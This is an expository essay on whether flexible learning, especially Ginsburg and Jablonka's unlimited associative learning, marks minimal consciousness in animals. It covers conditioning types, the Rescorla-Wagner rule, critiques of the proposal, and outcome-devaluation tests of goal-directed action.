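# Flexible Learning as a Marker of Minimal Consciousness: Unlimited Associative Learning, Goal-Directed Control, and the Cases That Test Them

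## Associative learning and the search for a behavioral sign of consciousness

Researchers who study animal consciousness have proposed flexible learning as one outward sign of it. The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka argue that any animal capable of an open-ended kind of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning, has experiences of some sort. In related work, researchers look for actions that an animal gives up once their outcome has lost its value. The idea that learning reveals a mind is much older. George Romanes, a follower of Darwin, proposed it in the 1880s, and by 1905 scientists were arguing over what it implied about ants, bees and crabs.

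The consciousness at issue is minimal consciousness, or sentience, which is the capacity for any experience at all, whether of a color, a smell or a pain. Birch (2019), in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, explains it with a dog chasing a ball across a field. Physical processes go on in both, but it feels like something to be the dog and not the ball. Minimal consciousness does not require language or self-reflection, but it is more than being awake, or noticing and reacting to one's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* points out that nobody disputes that animals are conscious in those ordinary senses.

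### Why animals call for indirect evidence

The science of human consciousness relies heavily on adults' reports of what they experienced. Experimenters flash a picture, ask whether the person saw it, and compare brain activity when the person says yes with brain activity when the person says no. Animals give no such reports. Researchers can partly make up for this in other mammals, which have a cortex much like the human one, by checking whether the relevant mechanisms are there. Fish and insects have no cortex. In Birch's view, this means that whatever supports experience in them, if anything does, must differ a good deal from its human counterpart, but it does not show that they lack experience.

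That leaves behavior as a main source of evidence, and most people already use it. They infer that a dog is in pain when it yelps and limps as a person might. The comparative psychologist Robert Yerkes thought in 1905 that this inference was more reasonable than it looks, because people also know one another's minds only by inference. But similar behavior can have different causes, as Birch (2020) shows with learned avoidance in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. People often avoid a thing because it once felt unpleasant, but learned avoidance also occurs in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain and in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimeter long with 302 neurons. Birch does not rule out that these systems are conscious, but calls it credulous to infer that they are from the avoidance alone. A useful sign has to be more selective, so the differences between kinds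 of learning matter.

### Kinds of conditioning

Associative learning is learning that one event goes with another. In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov made famous with dogs that salivated at the sound of a bell, both events are stimuli. Bouton's *Conditioning and Learning* gives the example of a person who eats fish, falls ill, and afterwards cannot bear to eat fish. The illness is the unconditioned stimulus, which matters to the person without any learning. The fish is the conditioned stimulus, which had no particular significance until the illness followed it.

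In instrumental conditioning, the learner connects an outcome with its own action. For example, a player of a racing game tries various streets, stumbles on a shortcut and takes it from then on. In the laboratory, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Unlike Pavlov's dog, which got food whatever it did, the rat gets food only if it presses the lever.

Timing also makes a difference, as the eyeblink experiment shows. When a tone is repeatedly followed by a puff of air to the eye, the subject learns to blink at the tone, just before the puff is due. In delay conditioning, the puff begins while the tone is still sounding. In trace conditioning, the tone stops and a silent gap of perhaps a second follows before the puff, so the subject must somehow link the two across the gap. Delay conditioning seems to need little of the brain. According to *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals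 on delay eyeblink conditioning*, the memory forms in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, in rabbits, cats, rats and mice. Trace conditioning has a longer association with awareness. *Animal sentience* cites work linking it to conscious perception in people, but cautions that other animals may learn about time gaps without conscious perception.

Learning can also build on earlier learning. In first-order conditioning, a signal is paired with an outcome. In second-order conditioning, a new signal is paired only with the old signal. *SSCC TD*, a paper on computer models of conditioning, describes an experiment that paired a light with food pellets over 84 presentations, then a click with the light over 16. An animal that learns both steps responds to the click, even though the click never came with food. The animal may have linked the click to the light, to the memory of food that the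 light calls up, or, as *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning* explains, merely to the response that the light had come to produce. The last would be a fairly modest achievement, and a response to the click does not by itself show which link the animal formed.

Finally, the signal may be simple, such as a single tone, or compound, with several features that the animal can tell apart, such as the colors, buzz and smell of a bee. Sometimes one feature is enough to predict the outcome. In harder cases, no single feature is enough, and the animal has to learn about the combination. A strict test of this is a task called negative patterning, in which food follows a tone or a light presented alone, but not the two together. An animal that responds to each alone but holds back when they occur together cannot be relying on either feature separately.

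### How little machinery simple learning needs

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for classical conditioning that is still the most influential in the field:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, define the terms. V is the associative strength of a stimulus, roughly how strongly it calls up the outcome, and ΔV is the change in that strength on one trial. The parameters α and β both lie between 0 and 1; α depends on how noticeable the stimulus is, and β on the character of the outcome. λ is the greatest associative strength the outcome can support. It is higher for bigger outcomes and zero on trials without the outcome. ΣV is the summed strength of all the stimuli present on the trial. The bracketed term, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the stimuli together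 led the animal to expect.

Suppose a tone comes before a puff of air, with α = 0.5, β = 0.8 and λ = 100. Each trial closes 0.4 of the remaining gap. On the fourth trial below, the experimenter leaves out the puff, and β stays the same for simplicity.

| Trial | V before | Error (λ − ΣV) | Change (0.4 × error) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, tone and puff | 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 2, tone and puff | 40 | 60 | 24 | 64 |
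| 3, tone and puff | 64 | 36 | 14.4 | 78.4 |
| 4, tone alone | 78.4 | −78.4 | −31.4 | 47.0 |

Learning is fast at first, then levels off, and it fades when the outcome stops occurring. Real animals show the same broad pattern. The procedure requires only one stored number, a subtraction and a multiplication.

The rule also accounts for blocking, an effect that looks like judgment. Leon Kamin gave rats a shock after one stimulus until they had learned the connection, then added a second stimulus and gave the same shock after the pair. The rats learned very little about the second stimulus. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit this result with ending the view that closeness in time is enough for learning. The rule explains the result without assuming that the rats recognized the second stimulus as redundant. If the first stimulus is already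 at 100, the error is 100 − 100 = 0, so the second gains 0.4 × 0 = 0.

The plain rule does not explain some other findings. In negative patterning, animals learn to respond to the tone and the light separately but to hold back when the two come together. The rule predicts the strongest response to the combination, because the tone and the light each approach 100 and together should produce an expectation of 200. Rescorla and Wagner handled this by treating the combination as an extra stimulus with its own strength, which at −200 cancels the other two. Second-order conditioning is harder to accommodate. The click gains strength when it comes with a fully trained light and no food, but the rule gives an error of 0 − 100 and predicts that the click's strength will fall below zero. The rule also does not represent time within a trial, so it does not distinguish a delay procedure from a trace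 procedure. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed some of these limits in the 1980s with temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one. The light's arrival raises the expectation of food, and that rise is enough to strengthen the click before it. Dudhabhate and Costa trace much of modern machine learning to this step.

Short formulas can also describe several of the more advanced forms of conditioning individually. A formula that fits an animal's learning curve does not settle whether the animal feels anything while it learns, but it does weaken the argument that the animal must feel something because it could not learn otherwise.

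### Two ways for a sign to mislead

A sign of consciousness produces a false positive when a system without experience shows it, and a false negative when someone takes its absence as proof that a conscious animal has no experience. Speech is a positive marker, meaning a trait that is evidence of consciousness when present but leaves the question open when absent. An adult who complains of toothache gives good evidence of pain, but a baby's silence is no evidence that it is comfortable. An excluding criterion is stronger, because any animal or system that fails it counts as not conscious.

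The choice between a positive marker and an excluding criterion changes what a defender has to prove. Someone who offers a positive marker only has to address false positives, while someone who offers an excluding criterion must also show that no conscious creature fails it, which is hard to show for newborns, people with brain damage and little-studied invertebrates. The choice also affects how hard the test should be. Requiring more complicated learning will tend to screen out reflex-like systems, but some animals that do have experiences may then fail as well, which is acceptable for a positive marker. An animal may also seem to lack an ability only because nobody has given it a suitable test.

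### The early debate over associative memory

Psychologists had good reasons to turn from reflexes to learning as a sign of consciousness. Washburn explains them in *Excerpts from Washburn's The Evidence of Mind* (2023), a reprint of pages from 1917. If movement in response to a force were enough, a bouncing ball would be conscious. If "choosing" between stimuli were enough, so would chlorine, which selectively combines with silver when a chemist mixes hydrochloric acid with silver nitrate. And in the human knee-jerk, the sensation comes only after the leg has started to move, so it can hardly cause the movement.

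The physiologist Jacques Loeb proposed associative memory instead. By this he meant, in effect, the capacity for classical conditioning, in which one stimulus comes to produce the effects of another that used to accompany it. Loeb reasoned that an animal that can learn has associative memory and therefore a mind. Romanes had also taken learning as evidence of mind, but he used it only as what would now be called a positive marker, explicitly declining to infer anything from its absence. Washburn read Loeb as treating missing evidence of mind as disproof, which in present terms makes associative memory an excluding criterion.

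Albrecht Bethe applied the stricter version. He found that a crab did not learn to avoid a dangerous object after five or more experiences, and concluded that it had no mental processes. From experiments on ants and bees, he concluded that they too were reflex machines. Yerkes, in *Animal Psychology and Criteria of the Psychic*, replied that later experiments had refuted these conclusions, and that the method was arbitrary because there was no clear basis for deciding how many attempts to allow an animal. A crayfish might need a hundred experiences to learn what a frog learned in twenty, a dog in five and a person in one.

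Yerkes's second objection was that learning might be too broad a criterion to exclude any organism. Nobody had yet shown that any organism was incapable of learning, and even *Stentor*, a single-celled creature, altered its responses after earlier stimulation. He concluded that researchers should ask how an animal learns, not just whether it does. Later biologists came to accept that single cells can learn only in non-associative ways, but *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* argues for reopening that question, based on Beatrice Gelber's neglected experiments on Pavlovian conditioning in *Paramecium*.

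Washburn was more doubtful still. She argued that slow learning is little evidence of consciousness, since a violin's wood responds differently after ten years of playing, and a blacksmith's muscles after a year at the forge, without consciousness being involved. A man who escapes a locked room by working out a combination, and opens the lock at once the next time, surely remembers what he did. But dogs and cats solve comparable problems slowly, and their nervous systems are too much like ours for slow learning to show that they lack consciousness. Washburn could find no sign of mind whose absence would prove that an animal had no mind.

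Auguste Forel, Hugo von Buttel-Reepen and Erich Wasmann, who studied insects and opposed Bethe, assembled evidence that insects do have memory. By Bethe's own standard this would have made insects conscious, yet all three warned that associative memory was not enough to establish consciousness. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* and side with the three against recent attempts to tie consciousness to associative learning, at least where the learning is of the basic kind.

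Ginsburg and Jablonka agree that only some kinds of learning indicate consciousness, and their proposal is largely an answer to Yerkes's demand for the right kind. Whether it is selective enough depends on how it handles borderline cases. Most people assume that a severed spinal cord and a simple robot feel nothing, and many assume the same of *C. elegans*, though with less confidence. If one of these systems failed a positive marker, that would not prove that it lacks experience. But if one passed, either it has experiences or the marker is unsound. Do criteria based on flexible learning exclude the systems generally thought to lack experience?

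## Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal: unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, just as scientists have none of consciousness, but they agree on enough clear cases to investigate how life began. Building on that agreement, the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti listed capacities that are together enough for life, then looked for a single trait that could not exist without all of them. Ginsburg and Jablonka have tried to do the same for consciousness, with a form of learning as the single trait.

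### The model: unlimited heredity as a marker of life

Gánti listed eight features that he called hallmarks of life. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, give them as maintaining a boundary, metabolism, stability, storing information, regulating the internal environment, growth, reproduction and death. Gánti also designed the chemoton, a model of a minimal living system. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, describe it as three coupled sets of chemical reactions, one for metabolism, one for the membrane, and one for information and regulation.

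The single trait is unlimited heredity, the capacity to form lineages that can continue indefinitely and vary in open-ended ways. DNA-based heredity is the only known biochemical example. It has more possible products than real lineages could try in the age of the universe. Gánti, and later the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, held that such heredity requires living systems. A long self-copying molecule in a chemical soup would not last without a metabolism to sustain it and a membrane around both.

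Viruses seem to be a counterexample because they have unlimited heredity, but many biologists do not count them as alive. Birch and colleagues reply that viruses reproduce only inside living hosts, so they could never have existed without cells. Computer viruses also depend on life, since living people wrote them. Both are derived implementations of unlimited heredity, and the claim concerns only original ones. Birch and colleagues intend the same reply to cover artificial systems that learn without having experiences.

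A transition marker is a trait whose presence shows that an evolutionary transition is complete. The argument that UAL marks the transition to consciousness has two premises. The first is that UAL, in its original, evolved form, requires all the hallmarks of consciousness, and the second is that any living organism with all the hallmarks is conscious. If both are true, an animal that shows UAL is conscious, and biologists can establish this through learning experiments without first agreeing on what consciousness is.

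Language would also qualify as a transition marker, but it would be of little use, because a marker gives only the latest possible date for the transition and few people doubt that consciousness is older than modern humans. Ginsburg and Jablonka needed an ability that requires every hallmark of consciousness but is simple enough for many animals to have.

### The hallmarks of consciousness

The hallmarks come from a survey of existing theories. Birch and colleagues list eight:

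- **Global accessibility and broadcast:** the brain brings together information from perception, memory and evaluation, and makes it available to all of these systems.
- **Binding and differentiation:** the animal perceives a blue box, and not blueness and boxness separately.
- **Selective attention and exclusion:** some stimuli stand out and others fade into the background.
- **Intentionality:** the animal represents the world and its own body.
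- **Integration over time:** the animal connects information from different moments.
- **An evaluative system:** things can be good or bad for the animal, and it can weigh one need against another.
- **Agency and embodiment:** the animal selects and controls the actions of a body.
- **Registration of self and other:** the animal distinguishes what it causes from what happens to it.

None of these has to be necessary for consciousness. Even a panpsychist, who thinks that all matter has some form of experience, could agree that a creature with all eight is conscious, while thinking that much less would do. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, had earlier called a similar list of seven characteristics individually necessary as well as jointly sufficient. Dropping the claim of necessity makes the list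 easier to accept. Adding capacities to the list makes it more plausible that they suffice for consciousness, but harder to show that one kind of learning requires them all.

### Five features of unlimited associative learning

A young bird encounters a stinging insect for the first time. The insect is striped, buzzes and has a particular smell. The bird has UAL if it can learn about such things in all five of the ways below. The right-hand column combines the reasons from Birch and colleagues (2020) and Bronfman and colleagues (2016).

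| Feature | Example | Hallmarks it is meant to need |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | The bird learns about the combination of stripes, buzz and smell | Binding, selective attention, and global accessibility if several senses are involved |
| Novel stimuli | The insect had no inborn or previously learned significance for the bird | An evaluative system that can give value to things for which evolution did not prepare the animal |
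| Second-order conditioning | The bird learns to avoid a bush because the insects come out of it | An evaluative system, and integration over time to build chains of associations |
| Trace conditioning | The bird connects the buzz with the sting although the buzzing stopped first | Integration over time |
| Flexible revaluation | The bird soon starts eating the insects once they no longer sting | An evaluative system that can quickly revise its values |

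The novelty requirement excludes some well-known learners. According to Bronfman and colleagues, the sea slug *Aplysia californica* can only strengthen or weaken connections between stimuli that already trigger its reflexes, so its learning is limited.

Three hallmarks are missing from the right-hand column because Birch and colleagues derive them from learning in general rather than from any single feature. To store a link between two stimuli, an animal must represent them in some way. To learn which actions bring rewards, it must be able to select actions and have a body to carry them out. It must also distinguish the effects of its own movements from other events. Otherwise, when it turned its head, it would mistake the shift in its view for movement in the world.

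These last requirements distinguish UAL less clearly from simpler learning. Nematodes and sea slugs also discount the effects of their own movements. When a command goes to the muscles, a copy goes to the sensory circuits and suppresses the reflex that the movement would otherwise trigger. Bronfman and colleagues recognize this and argue that UAL needs something richer, a model of the body that the animal keeps updating. But then the argument depends on how rich each hallmark must be for UAL.

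### Why the features are supposed to belong together

Birch and colleagues argue that the five features form a natural cluster rather than an arbitrary bundle, because in real environments each is of little use without the others. An animal often glimpses only part of a pattern, such as a flash of stripes among leaves, and has to fill in the rest. Once the whole pattern has a value, learning to associate something else with the glimpse amounts to second-order conditioning. To tell two patterns apart, the animal must keep one in mind while it examines the other, which resembles bridging the time gap in trace conditioning. All this learning would be of little help if the animal could not revise the values it assigns, because a predator can suddenly appear at a good feeding place.

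None of this is logically necessary, and it leads to predictions that could turn out false. The five abilities should tend to develop together in young animals and to occur together across species. Brain damage that impairs one should impair the others to some degree. Damage to the hippocampus, for example, impairs trace conditioning in people, rabbits and rats, so it should also impair second-order conditioning and learning about novel compounds. These predictions matter because researchers have usually tested the abilities one at a time. If the abilities are independent, finding two or three of them in an animal would be little evidence of the rest.

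The list itself has changed. Birch, reviewing Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, reports three features: compound stimuli, novel stimuli and second-order conditioning. The 2020 account added trace conditioning and flexible revaluation. In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg arranged the abilities into four groups and described them as jointly necessary for UAL:

- telling apart novel patterns with many features;
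- giving the same pattern different values in different conditions, and trading one need off against another;
- learning across a time gap;
- using earlier learning as the basis for more, which now includes generalizing and sorting things into categories as well as second-order conditioning.

An animal that met the 2019 standard could therefore fail the later ones. The additions reduce the risk of a false positive, but they also require more experiments before anyone can credit a species with UAL.

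### How large is "unlimited"?

"Unlimited" does not mean free of all constraints. Birch and colleagues mean that the possible associations are so numerous that no animal could form them all in its lifetime. A simple count shows how easily this happens. Suppose an animal can detect 40 features, each of which is either present or absent. The number of possible compounds is

2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776,

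or about 1.1 trillion. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. An animal that met a new compound every second, without sleeping, would get through about 0.2 percent of them. Even 32 features would be more than enough, with about 4.3 billion compounds. Second-order conditioning makes the total far larger, since any compound could in principle become a signal for any other.

The philosopher Adam Linson and two colleagues objected that an organism's surroundings shape how many variations it actually realizes. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) reply in *The learning-consciousness connection* that this is true but irrelevant, because their claim concerns what an animal could learn, not what it happens to learn.

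A more serious difficulty is that even a simple device can respond to this many compounds. If it stores one number for each of the 40 features and adds up the numbers for those present, it will respond to all 1.1 trillion compounds. But those responses all follow from 40 stored numbers, so the device cannot learn that a combination means something its parts do not. The number of compounds is impressive only if the animal can learn about combinations as such.

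### Why adding up the features is not enough

The adding device cannot learn negative patterning, a task in which food follows a tone or a light alone but not the two together. Here A stands for the tone, B for the light, 1 for a reward, and 0 for no reward.

| Stimulus | Correct prediction | Adding A and B | Adding A, B and a unit for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
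| A and B together | 0 | 2 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

Giving A and B other values does not correct the sum. The values with the smallest total squared error are 1/3 each, and they still predict 2/3 for the compound, twice as much as for either stimulus alone. Adding a response threshold does not help either, because if A and B each pass it alone, they pass it by more together. As Rescorla and Wagner recognized, the combination needs its own value, which is −2 when A and B are each worth 1.

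Bronfman and colleagues use the reverse case, in which A and B are each followed by something bad but the two together by something good. If bad counts as −1 and good as +1, A and B sum to −2, so the unit for the combination has to add +3 to reach +1. Under their strict definition of compound learning, the animal responds to the whole pattern but not to its features separately, or even to the same features in a different arrangement. The 2020 definition is looser, requiring only that the stimulus be a pattern of features the animal can tell apart. A bird might meet it by adding up the values of stripes, buzz and smell, so an experiment has to rule this out.

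One extra unit adds little complexity, so solving a single problem of this kind is weak evidence of anything sophisticated. The difficulty grows with the number of features. Forty features form 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and 1.1 trillion compounds in all. No brain could have a unit ready for every compound, so an animal with open-ended learning must form units for the combinations that matter as it meets them. The appeal to binding and selective attention is most convincing here, because something has to pick out the relevant features and treat them as one thing.

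### The minimal architecture

To show how the hallmarks work together, Birch and colleagues also sketched the simplest system that could support UAL, a counterpart to the chemoton, which is a model of the simplest living system. In their sketch, four specialized units handle sensory information, movement, memory and value. Each has two-way connections with a central association unit, which combines their signals and sends the result back.

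Bronfman and colleagues had earlier illustrated a similar model with an example. An exploring animal comes across a black, round, rigid ball. The sensory unit combines these features into one pattern, partly by comparing the incoming signals with expectations based on memory. Food then arrives and activates the value unit. The association unit calculates the prediction error, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and the link between the pattern and the appropriate movement strengthens accordingly. The memory unit keeps a trace of the episode, so the next time, the sight of the ball is enough to trigger the movement. The value of a reward also depends on the state of the body, so water is a stronger reward for a thirsty animal than for one that has just drunk.

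This design closely resembles the one in global workspace theory, a leading theory of human consciousness. On that theory, many specialized processes run in the brain at once without consciousness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processes. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* (Zacks and Jablonka, 2023) explains how information enters the workspace. The activity of a local process normally fades quickly, but it can trigger a sudden burst of activity in a small set of workspace neurons, which suppress their competitors and sustain the signal.

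Zacks and Jablonka also identify some differences. Workspace theory has five kinds of specialized process, including a dedicated attention system, whereas in the UAL model attention arises from amplification and inhibition within the other four. Workspace theory was based mainly on human studies and gives a special role to parts of the cortex, whereas the UAL model allows many brain structures to fill that role. They suggest that in early fish the counterpart of the hippocampus served as both a memory system and the workspace. Some workspace theorists also include verbal report and rational planning, but Birch and colleagues leave these out, arguing that infants and most animals could have a workspace without them.

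The resemblance supports the proposal, but only for people who already find workspace theory plausible. The behavior also does not guarantee the architecture. Birch and colleagues accept that a purely feedforward system, in which signals never return to earlier stages, could in theory perform UAL, but they see no reason to think that such a system could realistically have evolved. The inference from UAL to this architecture therefore depends on a judgment about what evolution was likely to produce.

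### Does UAL really require every hallmark?

In *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine (2021) doubts the first premise, that UAL requires all the hallmarks. She divides the hallmarks into two groups. Some correspond to UAL almost by definition, since learning about compounds tests for binding and trace conditioning tests for integration over time. UAL mostly redescribes these hallmarks, a fault Ginsburg and Jablonka had found in other theories. The rest, including agency, embodiment and the distinction between self and other, concern an animal's ability to represent its own body moving through space and to control its actions accordingly. Irvine thinks learning experiments are a poor way to detect this ability, because an animal can show that it bridges a time gap without showing that it can steer a complex body through changing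 surroundings.

Birch and colleagues discuss Irvine's point alongside a related one from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. An active animal has to respond to events in real time, whether or not it learns from them. Its rapid movements also cause many changes in what it senses, which it must distinguish from changes in the world around it. Godfrey-Smith suspects that these demands mattered more than learning in the evolution of animals.

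Birch and colleagues concede that Godfrey-Smith could be right about the evolutionary history. They add that abilities that evolved for learning can later serve other purposes, including moment-to-moment control of action. They also argue that an animal without a three-dimensional model of space might still experience smells and touches, contrary to proposals that make such a model essential. In their view, UAL requires only the broader ability to treat self-caused stimuli differently from other stimuli.

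This protects the premise by lowering the requirement. If the distinction between self and other can be that basic, UAL probably requires it, but much simpler kinds of behavior do too, so it adds little to the case for consciousness. If the hallmark means a stable point of view on the world, it adds much more, but Irvine's doubt remains about whether learning experiments can detect it. Irvine does not think this makes the research hopeless. Separate tests for separate groups of hallmarks could still make progress, though without the appeal of a single marker.

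### How strong the claim is

Birch and colleagues limit their claim that UAL is sufficient for consciousness to living organisms under the actual laws of nature. Because of the limit to actual laws, the claim doesn't depend on whether zombies, physical duplicates of people that have no experiences, are conceivable. The restriction to organisms matters more in practice. Bronfman and colleagues point out that an animal's brain works together with hormones, the immune system and electrical fields in its tissues, and that an artificial system might perform UAL without any of these. They do not claim that UAL would make such a system conscious.

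UAL is also only a positive marker, so failing the test does not show that an animal lacks consciousness. The commentator Jon Mallatt urged Birch and colleagues to go further and rule out consciousness in animals that lack internal maps of the world and their own bodies. They declined, partly because staying neutral on such questions makes agreement on the rest more likely. They do not rule out consciousness even in plants, although they find no evidence of UAL in them and note that other researchers failed to replicate a report of associative learning in peas. They also suspect that consciousness arose gradually, which would leave some animals neither clearly conscious nor clearly not.

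UAL also does not mark the point at which an individual becomes conscious. A newborn baby feels hunger long before it can show UAL, which depends on memories that take time to accumulate. Jablonka and Ginsburg explain that babies are born with a working brain architecture that evolved through selection for UAL, and that this architecture's activity is enough for experience. This avoids the absurd conclusion that newborns are not conscious, but it changes what the test measures. A learning experiment shows what kind of brain a species has. Whether a member of that species is conscious at a given moment depends on what its brain is doing, not on whether it is learning.

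Other statements in the same 2025 paper are harder to reconcile with a purely positive marker. Jablonka and Ginsburg write that limited associative learning does not entail consciousness. Taken literally, this means only that one cannot infer consciousness from such learning, and it leaves open whether some limited learners are conscious. But they also write that before UAL evolved, the world contained no integrated patterns that anyone could feel or perceive, and they compare it to a world in which a falling tree makes no sound. This could allow for simpler feelings that were not part of any pattern, but the comparison suggests that nothing was felt at all.

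That conclusion does not follow from the transition-marker argument. If the hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness but not necessary, the appearance of UAL gives the latest date by which consciousness had evolved, and earlier animals may have had experiences too. Concluding that they had none requires the further assumption that experience could not have begun without UAL. This comes close to using a positive marker to rule consciousness out, at least for the evolutionary past. The positions may differ partly because Birch co-wrote the more cautious papers of 2020 and 2021 but not the 2025 paper. In the 2021 reply, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka mention that they do not agree on everything.

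### Is UAL too demanding?

Several critics think that experience began with something simpler than unlimited associative learning. The philosopher Walter Veit calls his position an "evaluation-first view of consciousness". According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, Veit and the biologist Louis Irwin hold that to be conscious, an animal needs only feelings that let it evaluate its situation, and the sense of self that these feelings involve.

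A defender of UAL as a positive marker can accept all of this, because if Veit is right, animals with UAL are conscious and so are many others. The objection counts only against the stronger claim that nothing was felt before UAL. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that felt evaluation depends on all the abilities behind UAL, because feelings function only in combination with representation and the other abilities. They may be right, but this is a claim about necessity, and the survey of theories that produced the hallmarks was not meant to support such a claim.

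Irwin's challenge also raises the question of what kind of consciousness UAL marks the transition to. UAL might mark the arrival of a stable and well-developed consciousness, while a more limited sentience already existed in animals that lacked some of the hallmarks. In *Living and Experiencing*, a reply to critics, Jablonka and Ginsburg address the suggestion that UAL marks only a complex form of sentience.

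The comparison with life gives this suggestion some support. Irvine describes versions of Gánti's chemoton that are capable of only limited heredity but still count as minimal living systems. Unlimited heredity comes with a fuller kind of life. If the comparison holds, limited learning might go with a minimal kind of sentience, and UAL with a fuller kind. This possibility doesn't undermine UAL as a positive marker of sentience, but it makes it risky to infer from an animal's limited learning that it feels nothing.

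### Are the hallmarks enough for consciousness?

The second premise, that an organism with all eight hallmarks is conscious, rests largely on the claim that most theorists would accept the eight together as sufficient, even though they dispute which features are necessary. Birch and colleagues cite workspace theory, as well as rival theories on which even less is sufficient, such as the integration of perceptual information within the senses.

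Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, questions how far this agreement extends. A marker can depend on a theory without mentioning it. Gottlieb argues that trace conditioning clearly counts as evidence of consciousness on only a handful of theories, and extends this conclusion to the other parts of UAL because they are supposed to form a cluster. The argument is a good reason not to treat a single ability as a theory-neutral sign of consciousness. It is a weaker objection to the claim about the full set, since a theorist could doubt that trace conditioning alone is enough and still accept that a creature with all eight hallmarks has experiences.

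Higher-order theorists do not accept even that. They hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject is in some way aware of being in it. Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal, in *The Extra Ingredient*, start from subliminal perception, in which a person takes in a stimulus but sincerely denies perceiving it. They argue that such a person lacks awareness of the perception, so this awareness must be what makes a perception conscious. The hallmarks do not include it. They add that the hallmarks occur without consciousness. For instance, unconscious perception involves binding, the cerebellum integrates movement signals over time, and even an immune response distinguishes self from other.

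Birch and colleagues answer with a dilemma. Suppose someone sees a blue sky but has the higher-order thought that they are seeing a red one. If they experience blue, the thought made no difference to what they experienced, and it is unclear why it was needed. If they experience red, thoughts determine what experiences are like. But people can see far more shades than they have concepts for, so thoughts seem too coarse to do this. One version of the theory avoids the dilemma by having the higher-order state only tag a perception as reliable. Birch and colleagues doubt that this is still a higher-order theory, and say that such tagging could be part of how the brain unifies perception.

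The dilemma seriously challenges theories that rely on thoughts, but refuting one rival does not show that the hallmarks suffice. The examples of unconscious hallmarks are not decisive either, because capacities that can each occur without consciousness may still produce it together. Brown and colleagues accept this possibility but see no argument for it. They also complain that the features have almost nothing to do with one another, which the minimal architecture partly answers. Perhaps their most useful example is the immune system, which distinguishes self from other only in a very thin sense that nobody would count toward consciousness. The hallmarks must therefore be richer than that, but it is unclear how much richer, a difficulty that the philosophers Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers also raise.

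Montemayor (2021), in *Attention explains the transition to unlimited associative learning better than consciousness*, offers a rival interpretation of UAL. Attention selects information and makes it available for action and decision. Experiments suggest that people can attend to things they do not consciously see. If attention explains UAL, and every relevant kind of attention can occur unconsciously, then UAL might occur unconsciously too. It would then be a sign of access to information, but possibly not of consciousness.

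Birch and colleagues reply that recognizing a novel compound is a perceptual achievement that attention alone does not make possible. They also know of no evidence that anyone can perform the whole UAL package unconsciously. Montemayor's conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since unconscious attention in separate tasks does not show that a person could combine all these kinds of learning without awareness. But the lack of a counterexample means little if nobody has looked for one, and Birch noted in 2019 that no experiment had directly tested whether UAL requires consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka predict that people will be unable to perform UAL on stimuli they do not consciously perceive, and a clear exception would support Montemayor's view.

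The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whose view Jablonka and Ginsburg discuss, would accept that UAL indicates cognitive consciousness, in which information enters a global workspace and guides intelligent behavior. But in his view, UAL may not indicate phenomenal consciousness, which involves feeling. He attributes phenomenal consciousness only to some birds and mammals, based on behavior such as imaginative play and understanding what others feel.

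Jablonka and Ginsburg respond that UAL already entails the sense of self that Humphrey's theory depends on, and that the more elaborate self involved in understanding others came later. But Humphrey can agree that an animal with UAL keeps track of itself and still deny that it feels anything. The disagreement would be hard to settle with animal experiments, because both sides expect a bee with UAL to behave the same way.

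## Goal-directed action and habit as a test

Research on unlimited associative learning examines what an animal can learn, while a second line of research examines why an animal acts as it does. A rat that presses a lever for food may be under goal-directed control, which means it presses because it wants a pellet and knows that pressing produces one. Or it may be under habitual control, which means the sight of the lever triggers the movement because pellets have so often followed pressing. As long as the rat likes the pellets, an observer cannot tell the two apart.

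Much of the work on this distinction goes back to the psychologists Dickinson and Balleine and their collaborators. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine set two conditions for goal-directed action. The animal must represent its action as the cause of the outcome, and it must represent the outcome as a goal, something it currently values. A rat may meet only one of these conditions. It may know that pressing a lever brings pellets but not want any, or it may want pellets and press the lever without knowing that pressing brings them.

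### Devaluing the outcome

The standard test has three stages. *Investigating habits*, a review of methods, describes an early version by the psychologist Christopher Adams. Rats first learned to press a lever for food. Then, without any lever pressing, they ate the food and received lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, until they developed an aversion to the food. Finally, they returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food. Rats with a moderate amount of training now pressed less. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) explains that the usual control group gets the same food and drug on separate days, so it has no reason to connect them.

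The last stage gives no food because, if pellets still came, a rat with the aversion would press, taste something disgusting and press less from then on. Ordinary learning from bad results would weaken even a habit in this way. Without pellets, the aversion can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned at different times, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now nasty. Both groups press less as they find that no food comes, so they are best compared early in the test.

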